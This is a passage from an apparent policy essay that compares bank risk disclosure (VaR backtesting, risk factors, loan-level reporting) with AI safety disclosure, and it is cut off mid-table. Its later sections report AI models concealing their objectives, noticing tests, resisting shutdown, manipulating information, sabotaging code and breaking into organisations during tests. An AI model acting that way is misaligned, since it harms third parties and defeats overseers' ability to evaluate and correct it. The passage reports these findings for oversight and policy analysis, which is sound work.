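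Many banks' VaRs were also too high. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008) reconstructed daily figures for six Canadian banks from the graphs in their annual reports. Losses should have exceeded a correct 99 per cent VaR on about 74 of the 7,354 trading days, but they exceeded the banks' VaRs on only two. Overstating risk is better than understating it, but a reader who took the figures literally would have overestimated the banks' risk.

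Banks' VaR disclosures don't seem to have helped investors much when they most needed help. Long-Term Capital Management, a large hedge fund, announced enormous losses in September 1998, and the shares of many American banks fell sharply. Chipalkatti and Datar (2006), in *The relevance of value-at-risk disclosures*, looked for signs that investors had used the banks' VaRs to judge how much each bank might lose, and found no benefit from the disclosures.

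Finally, a bank can lower its VaR by changing the model used to calculate it. In April 2012 JPMorgan Chase reported an average VaR of $67 million for its Chief Investment Office, which invested the bank's surplus deposits. The following month it went back to an older model and restated the figure as $129 million. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations later found that the office had switched models in January, as its losses were growing, and that JPMorgan did not disclose the switch in its April report. The losses eventually passed $6 billion. The SEC's rule requires companies that make a material change to their model to explain why and to provide figures comparable with the previous year's. An AI developer that replaces a safety test could likewise run the old and new tests on the same AI model and publish both results.

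A study like Jorion's would also be possible for AI. A developer could forecast each quarter how often its model will take actions that users haven't authorised, and researchers could compare the forecasts with later counts. The researchers would need many quarters of data from several developers that count incidents in the same way, as well as figures on usage.

### Judging a model by its exceptions

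In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where supervisors from many countries agree on common standards, allowed banks to calculate their market-risk capital with their own VaR models. Supervisors therefore needed a way to catch faulty models without examining how each one worked. They chose backtesting, which compares a model's past predictions with what happened.

The supervisor counts exceptions, the days when the bank lost more than its 99 per cent VaR, over 250 trading days (about a year). A correct model should produce 2.5 on average. With four or fewer, the bank is in the green zone and nothing happens. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where, under the original rules, the supervisor would normally set its capital by multiplying its VaR by 3.4 to 3.85 instead of the usual 3. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the multiplier becomes 4 and the supervisor presumes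 that the model is faulty.

The test needs only two numbers a day, the VaR and the profit or loss. Its error rates are easy to calculate if exceptions occur independently. Let *p* be the true chance of an exception on any day. The probability of exactly *k* exceptions in 250 days is

C(250, *k*) × *p*<sup>*k*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>250 − *k*</sup>,

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding this up for *k* from 0 to 4 gives the chance of staying in the green zone. For a correct model, *p* is 0.01 and the chance is 89.2 per cent, so about one correct model in nine leaves the green zone each year through bad luck. Now suppose a bank's "99 per cent" VaR really covers only 98 per cent of days, so that *p* is 0.02. This model has twice as many bad days as it should, but it still has a 43.9 per cent chance of staying in the green zone.

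| Share of days the VaR really covers | Expected exceptions in 250 days | Chance of green (0–4) | Chance of yellow (5–9) | Chance of red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A red result is therefore strong evidence against a model, but a green result is only weak evidence that the model is sound. Moving the boundaries wouldn't solve this, because a stricter test would catch more bad models but also fail more good ones. More data would reduce both kinds of error. If a supervisor used 1,000 days of data and raised the alarm at 15 exceptions, a correct model would fail about 8 per cent of the time, and the 98 per cent model would pass only about 10 per cent of the time. But collecting that much data takes four years, and by then the bank has probably changed its model more than once.

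In practice, exceptions also come in clusters. Berkowitz and O'Brien found that the six banks they studied had fewer exceptions than predicted in most periods, but that VaR could be too low in abnormal periods such as 1998. A poor model can therefore be in the green zone after a year of calm markets. The count also doesn't reflect the size of the losses. A bank that loses a dollar more than its VaR on each of five days gets a worse result than one that loses a hundred times its VaR on a single day.

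Banks can also improve their results, intentionally or not, through the profit figures they use. VaR estimates what the existing portfolio could lose if the bank left it alone, so it should be compared with the gain or loss on that portfolio. Frésard and Pérignon (2010) found that most banks used figures that included fees, commissions and the day's new trades. If a bank with a VaR of $10 million loses $10.5 million on its portfolio but earns $1 million in fees the same day, it records a loss of $9.5 million and no exception. In real data and in simulations, including these items could lead supervisors to accept faulty models and could considerably reduce the capital banks had to hold. O'Brien and Berkowitz add that daily trading revenues don't get the accounting scrutiny that quarterly reports do.

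An outsider could apply the same test to an AI developer's claim that, for example, no more than one conversation in 10,000 would produce a seriously harmful answer. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a random sample of 25,000 conversations would contain 2.5 such answers on average, so the error rates would be almost the same as in the table. Someone independent would have to draw the sample and judge the answers. Otherwise the developer could leave out cases that its staff had later corrected, much as the banks let fees cover up trading losses.

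### Giving every bank the same portfolio

If two banks report different value-at-risk figures, a reader can't tell whether they are taking different risks or using different models. The Basel Committee separated these two causes by asking banks to apply their own models to identical hypothetical portfolios. Any difference in the results must then come from the models or from the rules supervisors have applied to them.

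In the first exercise on trading risk, which the Committee published in January 2013, 15 large banks assessed 26 portfolios. The capital required for the most diversified portfolio would have ranged from €13.4 million to €34.2 million, depending on the bank. Part of the spread arose because some supervisors had imposed larger multipliers than others. Much of the rest came from modelling choices, such as how many years of prices to use and whether to give recent days more weight. In a second exercise, which followed in December 2013, the 17 banks typically disagreed more about complicated products than about simple ones.

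The Committee also examined the banks' public disclosures and concluded that investors could not tell from them how much of the variation between banks reflected real differences in risk. This is a serious criticism of VaR as a disclosure, since Jorion had recommended it for comparing banks. Both findings can be true, however, because a bank with ten times as much at stake will have a higher VaR under almost any model, while a bank whose VaR is 50 per cent higher than a rival's may just have a more cautious model.

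In July 2013 the Committee reported a similar exercise on loans, with 32 banks. The banks largely agreed on how to rank borrowers by risk, and disagreed mainly about how risky the borrowers were in absolute terms. In extreme cases these differences could move a bank's capital ratio from 10 per cent to 8 or 12 per cent, though for most banks the effect was within one percentage point.

These exercises measured only how much the models disagreed, because nobody knew the right answer for an imaginary portfolio. All the banks could have been wrong, especially since they used the same few years of price history. The banks also knew that supervisors would compare their answers.

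AI developers could do something similar by having their safety teams assess the same model, or rate the same thousand conversations for harm, without seeing each other's results. They would need a reference model they could all use and an agreed list of questions about it. If one team rated the risk as low and another as high, readers would learn not to rely much on either rating in a system card.

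### Written warnings

Since 2005 the SEC has required most listed companies to include a risk factors section in their annual reports. Companies have a reason to list everything that could go wrong, since an investor who loses money will find it harder to sue over a danger the company warned about. Sceptics therefore expected these sections to be full of legal padding.

Campbell, Chen and colleagues tested this in *The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (2014), using annual reports from the first few years of the rule. They counted words associated with different kinds of risk, such as financial, legal and tax risk. Companies that faced more risk wrote more about it and gave more space to the kinds they were most exposed to. The disclosures were also related to later stock market measures of the companies' risk and value, which suggests that investors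 took notice. So the sections contained real information, even if much of the wording was defensive.

Specific warnings are more useful than general ones. For example, "We buy 70 per cent of our chips from one factory in Taiwan" is more informative than "We depend on a small number of suppliers", which could appear in almost any annual report. In *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016), Hope, Hu and Lu used software to count the names of people, places and organisations, the dates and the amounts of money in each risk-factor section, and divided the total by the section's length. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks.

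Changes in a report's text may be its most informative part. In *Lazy Prices* (2020), Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen compared American companies' reports from 1995 to 2014 with each company's own earlier ones. One of their measures divides the number of distinct words that two reports share by the number that appear in either. If two reports use 2,000 distinct words between them and share 1,800, their similarity is 0.9. Most companies repeat last year's report with small edits, so a low score means that somebody saw a reason to rewrite it.

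Companies usually changed their reports because of bad news. Those that made more changes had lower profits later and were more likely to go bankrupt. An investor who bought shares in the companies whose reports changed least and bet against those whose reports changed most would have earned up to 1.88 per cent a month, or over 22 per cent a year, after adjusting for the usual influences on share prices. The largest returns came from changes to the risk factors. Share prices barely moved when the reports came out, which suggests that few investors were comparing them with earlier ones. For example, in February 2010 Baxter International, a maker of medical equipment, published a report with new language about regulators' concerns over its infusion pumps. Its shares did not fall heavily until that spring, when it cut its profit forecast and the regulator ordered it to recall the pumps.

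These past returns may not have lasted once investors learned about the pattern. Companies may also have changed how they write. Georgiev's *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool* describes research showing that companies now avoid words that trading algorithms score as negative, because they know software will analyze their reports.

Regulators have had trouble making the risk factor sections shorter. The SEC reformed its rules in 2020 partly to reduce the sections' length, but Georgiev reports that 79 per cent of companies then used more pages. Jones Day's *SEC Outlines 2026 Disclosure Reform Priorities* (2026) reports that two senior SEC officials, including the chairman, criticised risk factors in February 2026 as excessively long and defensive. One idea they raised was a standard list of baseline risks. This might help if it removed the risks that all companies share and left the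 specific details that Hope and colleagues found useful. Georgiev worries more about boilerplate and thinks length was never the real problem, because professional investors can cope with long documents and set prices for everyone else.

The SEC may also require fewer companies to disclose in full. According to A&O Shearman's *The SEC’s Public Company Agenda* (2026), the SEC estimates that about 81 per cent of reporting companies would fall below the size threshold it has proposed for its most demanding requirements. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* lists the market-risk rule among the other rules the SEC could reconsider.

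Company reports can also leave out serious harm to the public. American companies generally have to disclose what is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor, and Georgiev points out that this depends on the size of the company. A very large company can lawfully omit something that would be a major event at a smaller one. An AI accident could hurt thousands of people and still cost a giant technology company too little to be material.

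The method of *Lazy Prices* would be easy to apply to system cards. A reader could compare each card with the previous one and look for tests that have disappeared or promises that have become vaguer. This would require a dated archive of every version, including versions the developer edited after publication.

### Records of individual loans

Banks often bundle thousands of loans into securities, which they sell or use as collateral for their own borrowing. Investors used to get mostly summaries, such as the average size of the loans and the proportion in arrears. In January 2013 the European Central Bank began requiring banks that wanted to borrow from it against such securities to report the characteristics and performance of every loan in a standard format.

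Ertan, Loumioti and Wittenberg-Moerman found in *Enhancing Loan Quality Through Transparency* (2017) that securitised loans banks made under the new regime were less likely to default than earlier ones. Borrowers who fell behind owed less and caught up sooner, and the banks lost less on loans that did default.

Economic conditions also differed for loans from different years, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the rule without further evidence. But the improvement was greater at banks that reported in more detail and at banks under stronger pressure from investors, a pattern that a general economic recovery wouldn't obviously produce. Ertan and colleagues conclude that the banks improved their lending because outsiders could now see the results. If so, the disclosure reduced the risk as well as informing readers about it.

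The rule had two advantages over VaR. Banks reported facts about loans instead of the output of a model, so analysts could group the loans as they liked and test their own theories. The central bank also gave banks a reason to report, because a bank that refused would lose a source of cheap funding.

The equivalent for AI would require developers to record every serious incident and failed safety test in a standard form, with the date, the exact version of the model, what happened and which safeguard failed. A trusted body would probably have to hold these records, since some would contain customers' private data or instructions attackers could use. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) argue in *AI Governance through Markets* that standardised disclosures would allow insurance, auditing, purchasing standards and investors' own checks to reward safer development. Insurers and large customers could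 take the role of the central bank by refusing to deal with developers that don't report.

### Making banks pay for a bad forecast

In 1995 Paul Kupiec and James O'Brien, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, proposed that supervisors stop judging banks' risk models. Under their precommitment approach, a bank would state the largest trading loss it would make over the next quarter and hold that much capital. If it lost more, it would pay a penalty. The supervisor would need to know only the bank's stated maximum loss and its actual loss.

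A suitable penalty gives the bank a reason to be honest. Suppose it costs the bank *k* to hold an extra dollar of capital for the quarter, and the penalty is *f* for each dollar by which the loss exceeds the commitment. If the bank raises its commitment by a dollar, it pays *k* for certain, but it saves *f* if the loss turns out to be above the commitment. Let *q* be the probability of that. The bank gains by raising its commitment as long as *q* × *f* is greater than *k*, so it stops where

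*q* = *k* / *f*.

If *k* is one cent and *f* is a dollar, the bank will choose the loss it believes it has a 1 per cent chance of exceeding, which is its true 99 per cent VaR for the quarter, given everything it knows. A bank would gain nothing by basing its commitment on a model that understated its risk. The supervisor could make banks more cautious by raising the penalty, without seeing their models.

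The weakness is that the penalty doesn't deter a bank that has nearly failed. Suppose a bank has only $2 million of its shareholders' money left and can make a bet that will win or lose $50 million with equal probability. If the bet wins, the shareholders gain $50 million. If it loses, the bank fails, but limited liability means they lose only the $2 million. A penalty of $10 million or $100 million makes no difference to them, since the bank couldn't pay it. The supervisor might also hesitate to fine a weak bank for fear of causing it to fail, and the bank might count on that. Several large banks took part in a trial of the scheme in the late 1990s, but regulators never adopted it.

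A supervisor can partly fix this by collecting a deposit in advance or by restricting a bank's trading before its capital runs out. But a deposit deters the bank only up to the amount deposited, and restricting trading early requires the supervisor to judge how weak the bank is, the kind of judgement that precommitment was meant to avoid.

An AI developer could promise to keep incidents of a defined kind below a set number each quarter, and put down a deposit that it would lose if it broke the promise. An independent body would have to count the incidents, because the penalty would give the developer a reason not to look for them. The scheme would work best for frequent, moderate harms. A start-up that is running out of money has as little to lose as the failing bank, and a catastrophe could cost more than even a rich developer could pay.

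## What AI developers disclose

Frontier AI developers publish several kinds of documents about risk. They release a system card with each major model. A safety framework describes which dangerous abilities the developer will test for and which safeguards it will add if a model has those abilities. A risk report covers the danger from a developer's models more broadly, including models that only its own staff use. When something goes wrong, the developer may publish an incident report. A developer that sells shares to the public must also file documents with the securities regulator, and investors can sue if those documents mislead them.

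### One claim in a system card

The system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025, describes a test of whether the model would help somebody acquire a biological weapon. The result is out of date, because Anthropic has since released much more capable models, but it is still a good example because Anthropic gave the scores, the margins of error and the thresholds. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. Graders marked the plans.

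The participants with only the internet averaged 25 per cent and those with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent, both give or take 13 points, so the average score was about 2.5 times as high with Claude. Anthropic believed that a factor of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. Although the result was below the lower threshold, Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stricter safeguards, and released it with them.

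A reader can check whether this caution was reasonable. If the margins are 95 per cent intervals and the errors in the two groups are independent, the true factor has an approximate 95 per cent interval of

(63/25) × exp(±√((13/25)² + (13/63)²)),

or about 1.4 to 4.4. The test therefore doesn't show whether the true factor was above or below 2.8, though a factor of 5 looks unlikely.

The scores may not match what a real attacker could achieve. A plan that looks good on paper may fail in a laboratory, and an attacker may have more skill than the participants or more than two days. Participants who were new to the model may also have got less out of it than an experienced user would.

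The hardest step is estimating the risk from the scores. Anthropic had to decide that multiplying scores by 2.8 is acceptable and multiplying them by 5 is not. That decision depends on how many people might try to build a weapon, how often they would fail without help, and how much a better plan improves their chances. An outsider who disagrees with Anthropic about any of these can't redo the calculation without seeing how it was done. Repeating the trial is also difficult, because publishing a detailed marking scheme for such plans would help attackers. Readers can reasonably conclude that the model helped these participants considerably, but they can't tell how much more likely an attack became.

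### Reporting tests in a standard form

In August 2025 Tegan McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what developers should report about tests of a model's dangerous abilities. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society before proposing it. The first version covers tests of chemical and biological abilities, and its items fall into six groups.

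| Group | What the developer should report | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | The ability the test measures, the kind of attack it relates to, the score that would cause concern, and a sample question | Whether a high score is dangerous |
| Construction and grading | The number and type of questions, how graders marked them, and how anyone checked the marking | Whether the score measures what it should |
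| Elicitation | The version of the model, whether its safeguards were on, and the prompts and tools the testers used | Whether the model could have done better |
| Performance | Typical and best scores, the number of runs and the margin of error | Whether the result is luck |
| Baseline | How people did on the same test, and who they were | Whether the model adds anything to what people can already do |
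| Interpretation | What the developer concluded, and which results would have changed its mind | Whether the test had any influence on the decision |

The Claude trial shows why a baseline is useful. If Anthropic had published only the 63 per cent figure, readers would not have known whether the participants could have done as well with a search engine.

An honest report can mislead readers most through its choice of elicitation methods, which testers use to draw out a model's abilities. Suppose a model answers 40 per cent of questions correctly when testers ask each one once, but 60 per cent when it can search the web and testers keep the best of ten answers. Both scores are accurate, but a determined attacker will get results closer to the second. A developer that publishes only the first therefore makes its model look safer than it is.

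Developers do not have to use the STREAM standard, and one that fills in every item may still have chosen an easy test. The items on interpreting results are probably the most valuable, because once a developer has written down which result would have stopped a release, readers can hold it to that when its next model scores higher.

### What surveys of disclosure found

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives a company one point for each of 100 items of information it discloses. The items cover how the company built its model, what the model can do and how people use it. The 13 companies in the 2025 edition averaged about 40 points, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power and what happened after release.

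The fall doesn't prove that the same companies became more secretive, because the researchers had changed many of the items and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. A high score doesn't mean that a model is safe. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) criticises the original 2023 index because it is unclear what effect better disclosure on each item should have.

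In late 2025, Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. They were low partly because the criteria were demanding, but even the highest-scoring company could have reached 52 per cent by adopting other companies' practices where they were better than its own.

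Neither survey assesses whether the evidence in a system card supports its conclusion. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety practices, examined this for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025). He found that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often seemed to show strong capabilities, meant the models were safe. This problem was worst for biological and cyber threats. He also thought the companies underestimated their models' capabilities by putting too little effort into testing, and published too little for outsiders to tell by how much. This is one critic's reading, made without a scoring system, and it predates many current models. But readers can easily check it by looking for the missing explanations in the same reports.

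### What the law requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with revenue above $500 million a year that have trained a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which legislators amended to resemble the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of general-purpose models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026.

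| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | European Union (AI Act and code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents for the public | Safety framework, and a report with each new model | Similar to California's | Summaries, where necessary |
| Documents for the government | Summaries of the risk from models in internal use, normally every three months | Filings with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Full safety framework and a report on each model |
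| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has a defence if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable at the time. Developers may black out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but they must describe what they removed and why, so readers at least know that something is missing.

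The penalties differ greatly. Three per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.59 billion would be about $138 million. California's maximum fine for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic took in about every 15 minutes in the year to September 2026, when its revenue was $35 billion. Bad publicity and the threat of stricter laws may well deter a large developer more than the fine does.

The European rules require more of AI developers than California's do, but outsiders see less under them. The fullest reports go to the European Commission's AI Office, and insurers and customers can't read them. In California, the public can read a developer's own summary of its risk assessments but has no right to see the test logs behind it.

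### Anthropic's prospectus

A company going public files a prospectus with the SEC. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially in June 2026, and Reuters saw a version in September. The public version followed on 26 October. The SEC declared the registration effective on 18 November, the day Anthropic set its share price (Anthropic, 2026). Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who buy the shares can sue over a false statement of an important fact without proving that the company meant to deceive them, so a company has reason to get its facts right.

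Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A chart in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives the section's length as 69,800 words, more than four times Meta's 15,600. Length alone means little, though. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks.

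Many of the warnings could never be proven false. For example, according to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share this concern. Its warning that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic incident is also impossible to disprove, but an insurer may still find it useful to know that Anthropic thinks so.

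Some warnings are more informative because they concern what Anthropic can find out about its own models. The company wrote that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, for example by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they follow human intentions "may decline as a result". CNA's *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* reports that the company had made a related point in the September draft, where it wrote that models' potential awareness of tests "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety". Both statements are reasons to be more cautious about good results in Anthropic's system cards, but neither indicates how much to discount them.

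Companies can also describe something that has already happened as only a possibility. Anthropic wrote in its draft IPO filing that its models could try to "resist shutdown" and "conceal or manipulate information". Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* points out that Anthropic's own research had already found models manipulating information and sabotaging code in controlled tests. A federal appeals court has allowed investors to sue Alphabet and Facebook for describing a problem as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Anthropic did give some real examples, citing recent cybersecurity incidents to illustrate the danger of autonomous AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

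The prospectus also contains many checkable facts. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* describes one about misuse. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets. Anthropic believed the Chinese state sponsored the group, and a limited number of the attempts succeeded. The targets and investigators could confirm or dispute this account. Court records confirm that Anthropic is fighting the Pentagon over being designated a "supply-chain risk".

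The most exact figures developers disclose are financial. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports revenue of $16.29 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. The September draft of the prospectus did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety. Anthropic had said separately that about 6 per cent of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work in a sample week in July. A single week chosen by the company is weak evidence about a full year, and the figure excludes the computing power that customers use.

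Reuters counted about 80 pages of risk factors in the 261-page main body of the September draft. Risk factors therefore fell from 31 to 28 per cent of the document by October, although the two page counts may not cover the same parts. The best-known warnings, including those about existential risk, shutdown and blackmail, appear in both versions. Some business information changed more. According to Eastern Eye, the draft showed that two customers provided nearly a quarter of revenue in 2025. The October version showed that no customer provided more than a tenth in the first nine months of 2026, and that the top five together provided about a quarter. An investor could see that Anthropic had become less dependent on its two biggest customers. The press reports of the two versions contain no comparable figure for whether its models had become safer.

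Anyone can now compare the versions more thoroughly, because the SEC requires companies to publish their confidential drafts at least 15 days before they start pitching to investors. It also releases its staff's letters questioning the company, and the company's replies, some weeks after the registration takes effect. These letters may reveal more than the warnings, since they show which claims the staff thought needed support.

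Journalists mostly treated the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus as remarkably frank. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, argues instead that the company mentions existential risk only briefly, treats the problem of controlling its models as fairly ordinary and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Both views fit the text, because Anthropic went much further than companies normally do in a prospectus but less far than some of its own staff. Its safety researcher Evan Hubinger, for example, has put the chance that AI kills humanity within a decade at more than 10 per cent.

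Investors bought the shares anyway. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic priced them at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and that they ended their first day at $97.17. This suggests that a company can warn of human extinction and still raise a record amount of money. It doesn't prove that investors ignored the warnings, since they had known about the main ones for weeks and might have paid even more without them.

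### Extending securities disclosure to AI risk

The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly argued in *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand* (2023) that AI companies should regularly report, in a consistent form, the measurements they use to run their systems. He compared this with accounting standards, which let investors and tax authorities understand very different businesses. O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss later founded the AI Disclosures Project to develop the idea.

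Much of the system needed for regular disclosure already exists in financial reporting. Listed companies report every quarter, auditors check their accounts, and executives who sign false reports can go to prison. If AI developers had to report incidents, usage and safety spending in the same way, outsiders could follow the figures over time and compare companies, and developers couldn't choose to report only a favorable period. Measurements that a company already uses internally also have an advantage over ones that a regulator invents, because a company that relies on a number to run its business has a reason to keep it accurate.

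Securities law protects people who buy shares, but most of the people an AI model might harm don't own any. Reflecting this focus on investors, Anthropic warned that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could lead to a public backlash and new regulations that "could adversely affect our business".

Securities disclosure does not work for the worst outcomes. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform the same if AI killed everyone. Investors gain nothing by discounting a share for the risk of a disaster that nobody would survive. They have a financial reason to ask about data breaches and lawsuits, but hardly any to ask about extinction.

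Lawmakers could borrow the methods of securities law without limiting disclosure to what matters to investors. They could require a developer to report any incident above a fixed level of harm to the public, even if it cost the company almost nothing. They would also have to cover private companies, because a developer that never sells shares to the public doesn't have to publish a prospectus or annual report. And they would have to let people other than shareholders enforce the rules, because someone whose hospital records were leaked by an AI agent has no claim under the Securities Act, even if the developer's prospectus was misleading.

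### Incident reports

Incident reports describe events that have already happened, whereas system cards and prospectuses mostly describe what might happen. An incident report can therefore refute a claim of safety in a way that a test can't. CNA, for example, mentions a report that an OpenAI model had breached Australia's health system database. One confirmed case of this kind is enough to show that the safeguards of the time could fail, though not how often they did.

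In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident, Reuters reported. A customer who checked the models' record in May would have found none of these incidents.

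That delay included the time Anthropic took to notice the incident and the time it then took to tell the public. An incident report should therefore give the dates when the incident happened, when the developer discovered it and when the developer disclosed it. A long gap before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long gap between discovery and disclosure suggests reluctance to disclose or a slow investigation.

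California law might not have required Anthropic to report the incidents. Its definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that hurts nobody seems to fall outside most of these categories. If so, the public learned about the incidents because Anthropic chose to disclose them, and a less forthcoming developer could have said nothing.

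A count of incidents also isn't a rate. Let *N* be the number of tasks a developer's models carry out, *r* the chance that a task causes an incident, *d* the chance that the developer notices it and *q* the chance that the developer then reports it. The expected number of reports is

*N* × *r* × *d* × *q*.

An outsider who wants to know the incident rate, *r*, usually sees only the number of incidents a developer reports. Suppose two developers each run ten million tasks and report every incident they notice. The first has one incident per million tasks and notices 80 per cent of them, so it reports about eight. The second has five per million but notices only 10 per cent, so it reports about five, fewer than the first even though its incident rate is five times as high.

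Usage figures would remove only one of the unknowns. Another is the share of incidents that the developer's monitoring catches (*d*), which somebody could estimate by staging harmless incidents and counting how many it detects. Small counts add further uncertainty. If incidents occur independently, a count of three is consistent, with 95 per cent confidence, with a true average of anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8. The range is wider if several incidents have the same cause, such as a misconfigured test environment.

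Customers and insurers who simply prefer the lower count would also punish a developer for searching its old logs and publishing what it finds.

### Three disclosure fallacies

Shen and colleagues identify three mistakes that lawmakers make when they require AI companies to disclose their training data. Lawmakers demand information that doesn't serve the purpose of the law, they don't make sure it is accurate, and they assume that publishing it will change what companies do. The paper is about training data, not safety, but the same mistakes could affect any of the documents above.

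The first mistake is to disclose information that doesn't serve the purpose of the disclosure. Under California's AB 2013, for example, developers publish a general summary of their training data. If the aim is to protect authors, this is too vague, because an author needs to be able to ask whether a particular book is in the data, and no current law provides for that. System cards are meant to show whether a model is acceptably safe, but many give a score without the reasoning that connects it to the risk. A prospectus, by contrast, gives investors the detailed information about revenue, debts and customers that securities law is meant to provide, and it seems inadequate only when someone wants to use it for another purpose.

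The second mistake is weak enforcement. Shen and colleagues show that the American authorities have done little to check nutrition labels, which advocates of AI disclosure often cite as a model. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration found in random samples that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The authorities later stopped this kind of sampling, and the agency won only two court injunctions against misleading labels between 1998 and 2008. AB 2013 names no agency to enforce it, and the penalty is at most $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a lawsuit, which can cost much more than the penalty.

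SB 53 is stronger on paper, since it lets the attorney general enforce it and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Some safety claims are also easier to verify than claims about training data. An outsider with the same questions and the same version of the model can repeat a test of harmful answers, but nobody can tell by questioning a model whether the people in its training data consented. Enforcement is therefore less of a problem for test results than for training data. It may be a worse problem for incidents, because an outsider can't search a developer's logs for incidents the developer didn't report.

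The third mistake is to expect too much from readers. Americans taking out a federal home loan may face 50 disclosure forms, and few people can absorb that much information. Companies also adapt to the rules in unhelpful ways. After a law made food producers declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, because they were less likely to face a penalty for declaring too much than too little. A similar incentive helps explain the length of Anthropic's risk factors.

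The paper is a little too pessimistic on this last point, though. Securitised loans improved after the European Central Bank required banks to report on each one, without ordinary borrowers having to read anything. Shen and colleagues themselves recommend writing disclosures for journalists, academics and non-profits who can interpret them for others.

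## Testing a model through its outputs

An evaluator with only black-box access can estimate how often a model fails by testing it on a sample of inputs and counting the failures. The hard part is choosing test inputs that resemble those the model will receive in use.

### From a sample to a failure rate

The tester chooses a population of inputs, such as all the questions customers might ask a bank's chatbot in a month, and draws a random sample from it. The tester then runs each sampled question through the model and decides whether the answer counts as a failure. If 12 of 400 answers are failures, the estimated failure rate is 3 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.2 per cent.

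If none of the 400 answers is harmful, the estimate is zero, but nobody should conclude that the model never fails. It is more useful to ask how high the failure rate could plausibly be. Let *p* be the true rate. If the trials are independent, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This chance shrinks as *p* rises, and it reaches 5 per cent when

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05.

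Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

If a model completes *n* trials without a failure, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent, because a model with a higher failure rate would have had more than a 95 per cent chance of failing at least once. The true rate may be far lower than the bound. The bound rises to about 4.7/*n* with one failure and about 6.3/*n* with two.

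| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Time at one trial per second | Failures in a billion uses at this rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes | 10 million |
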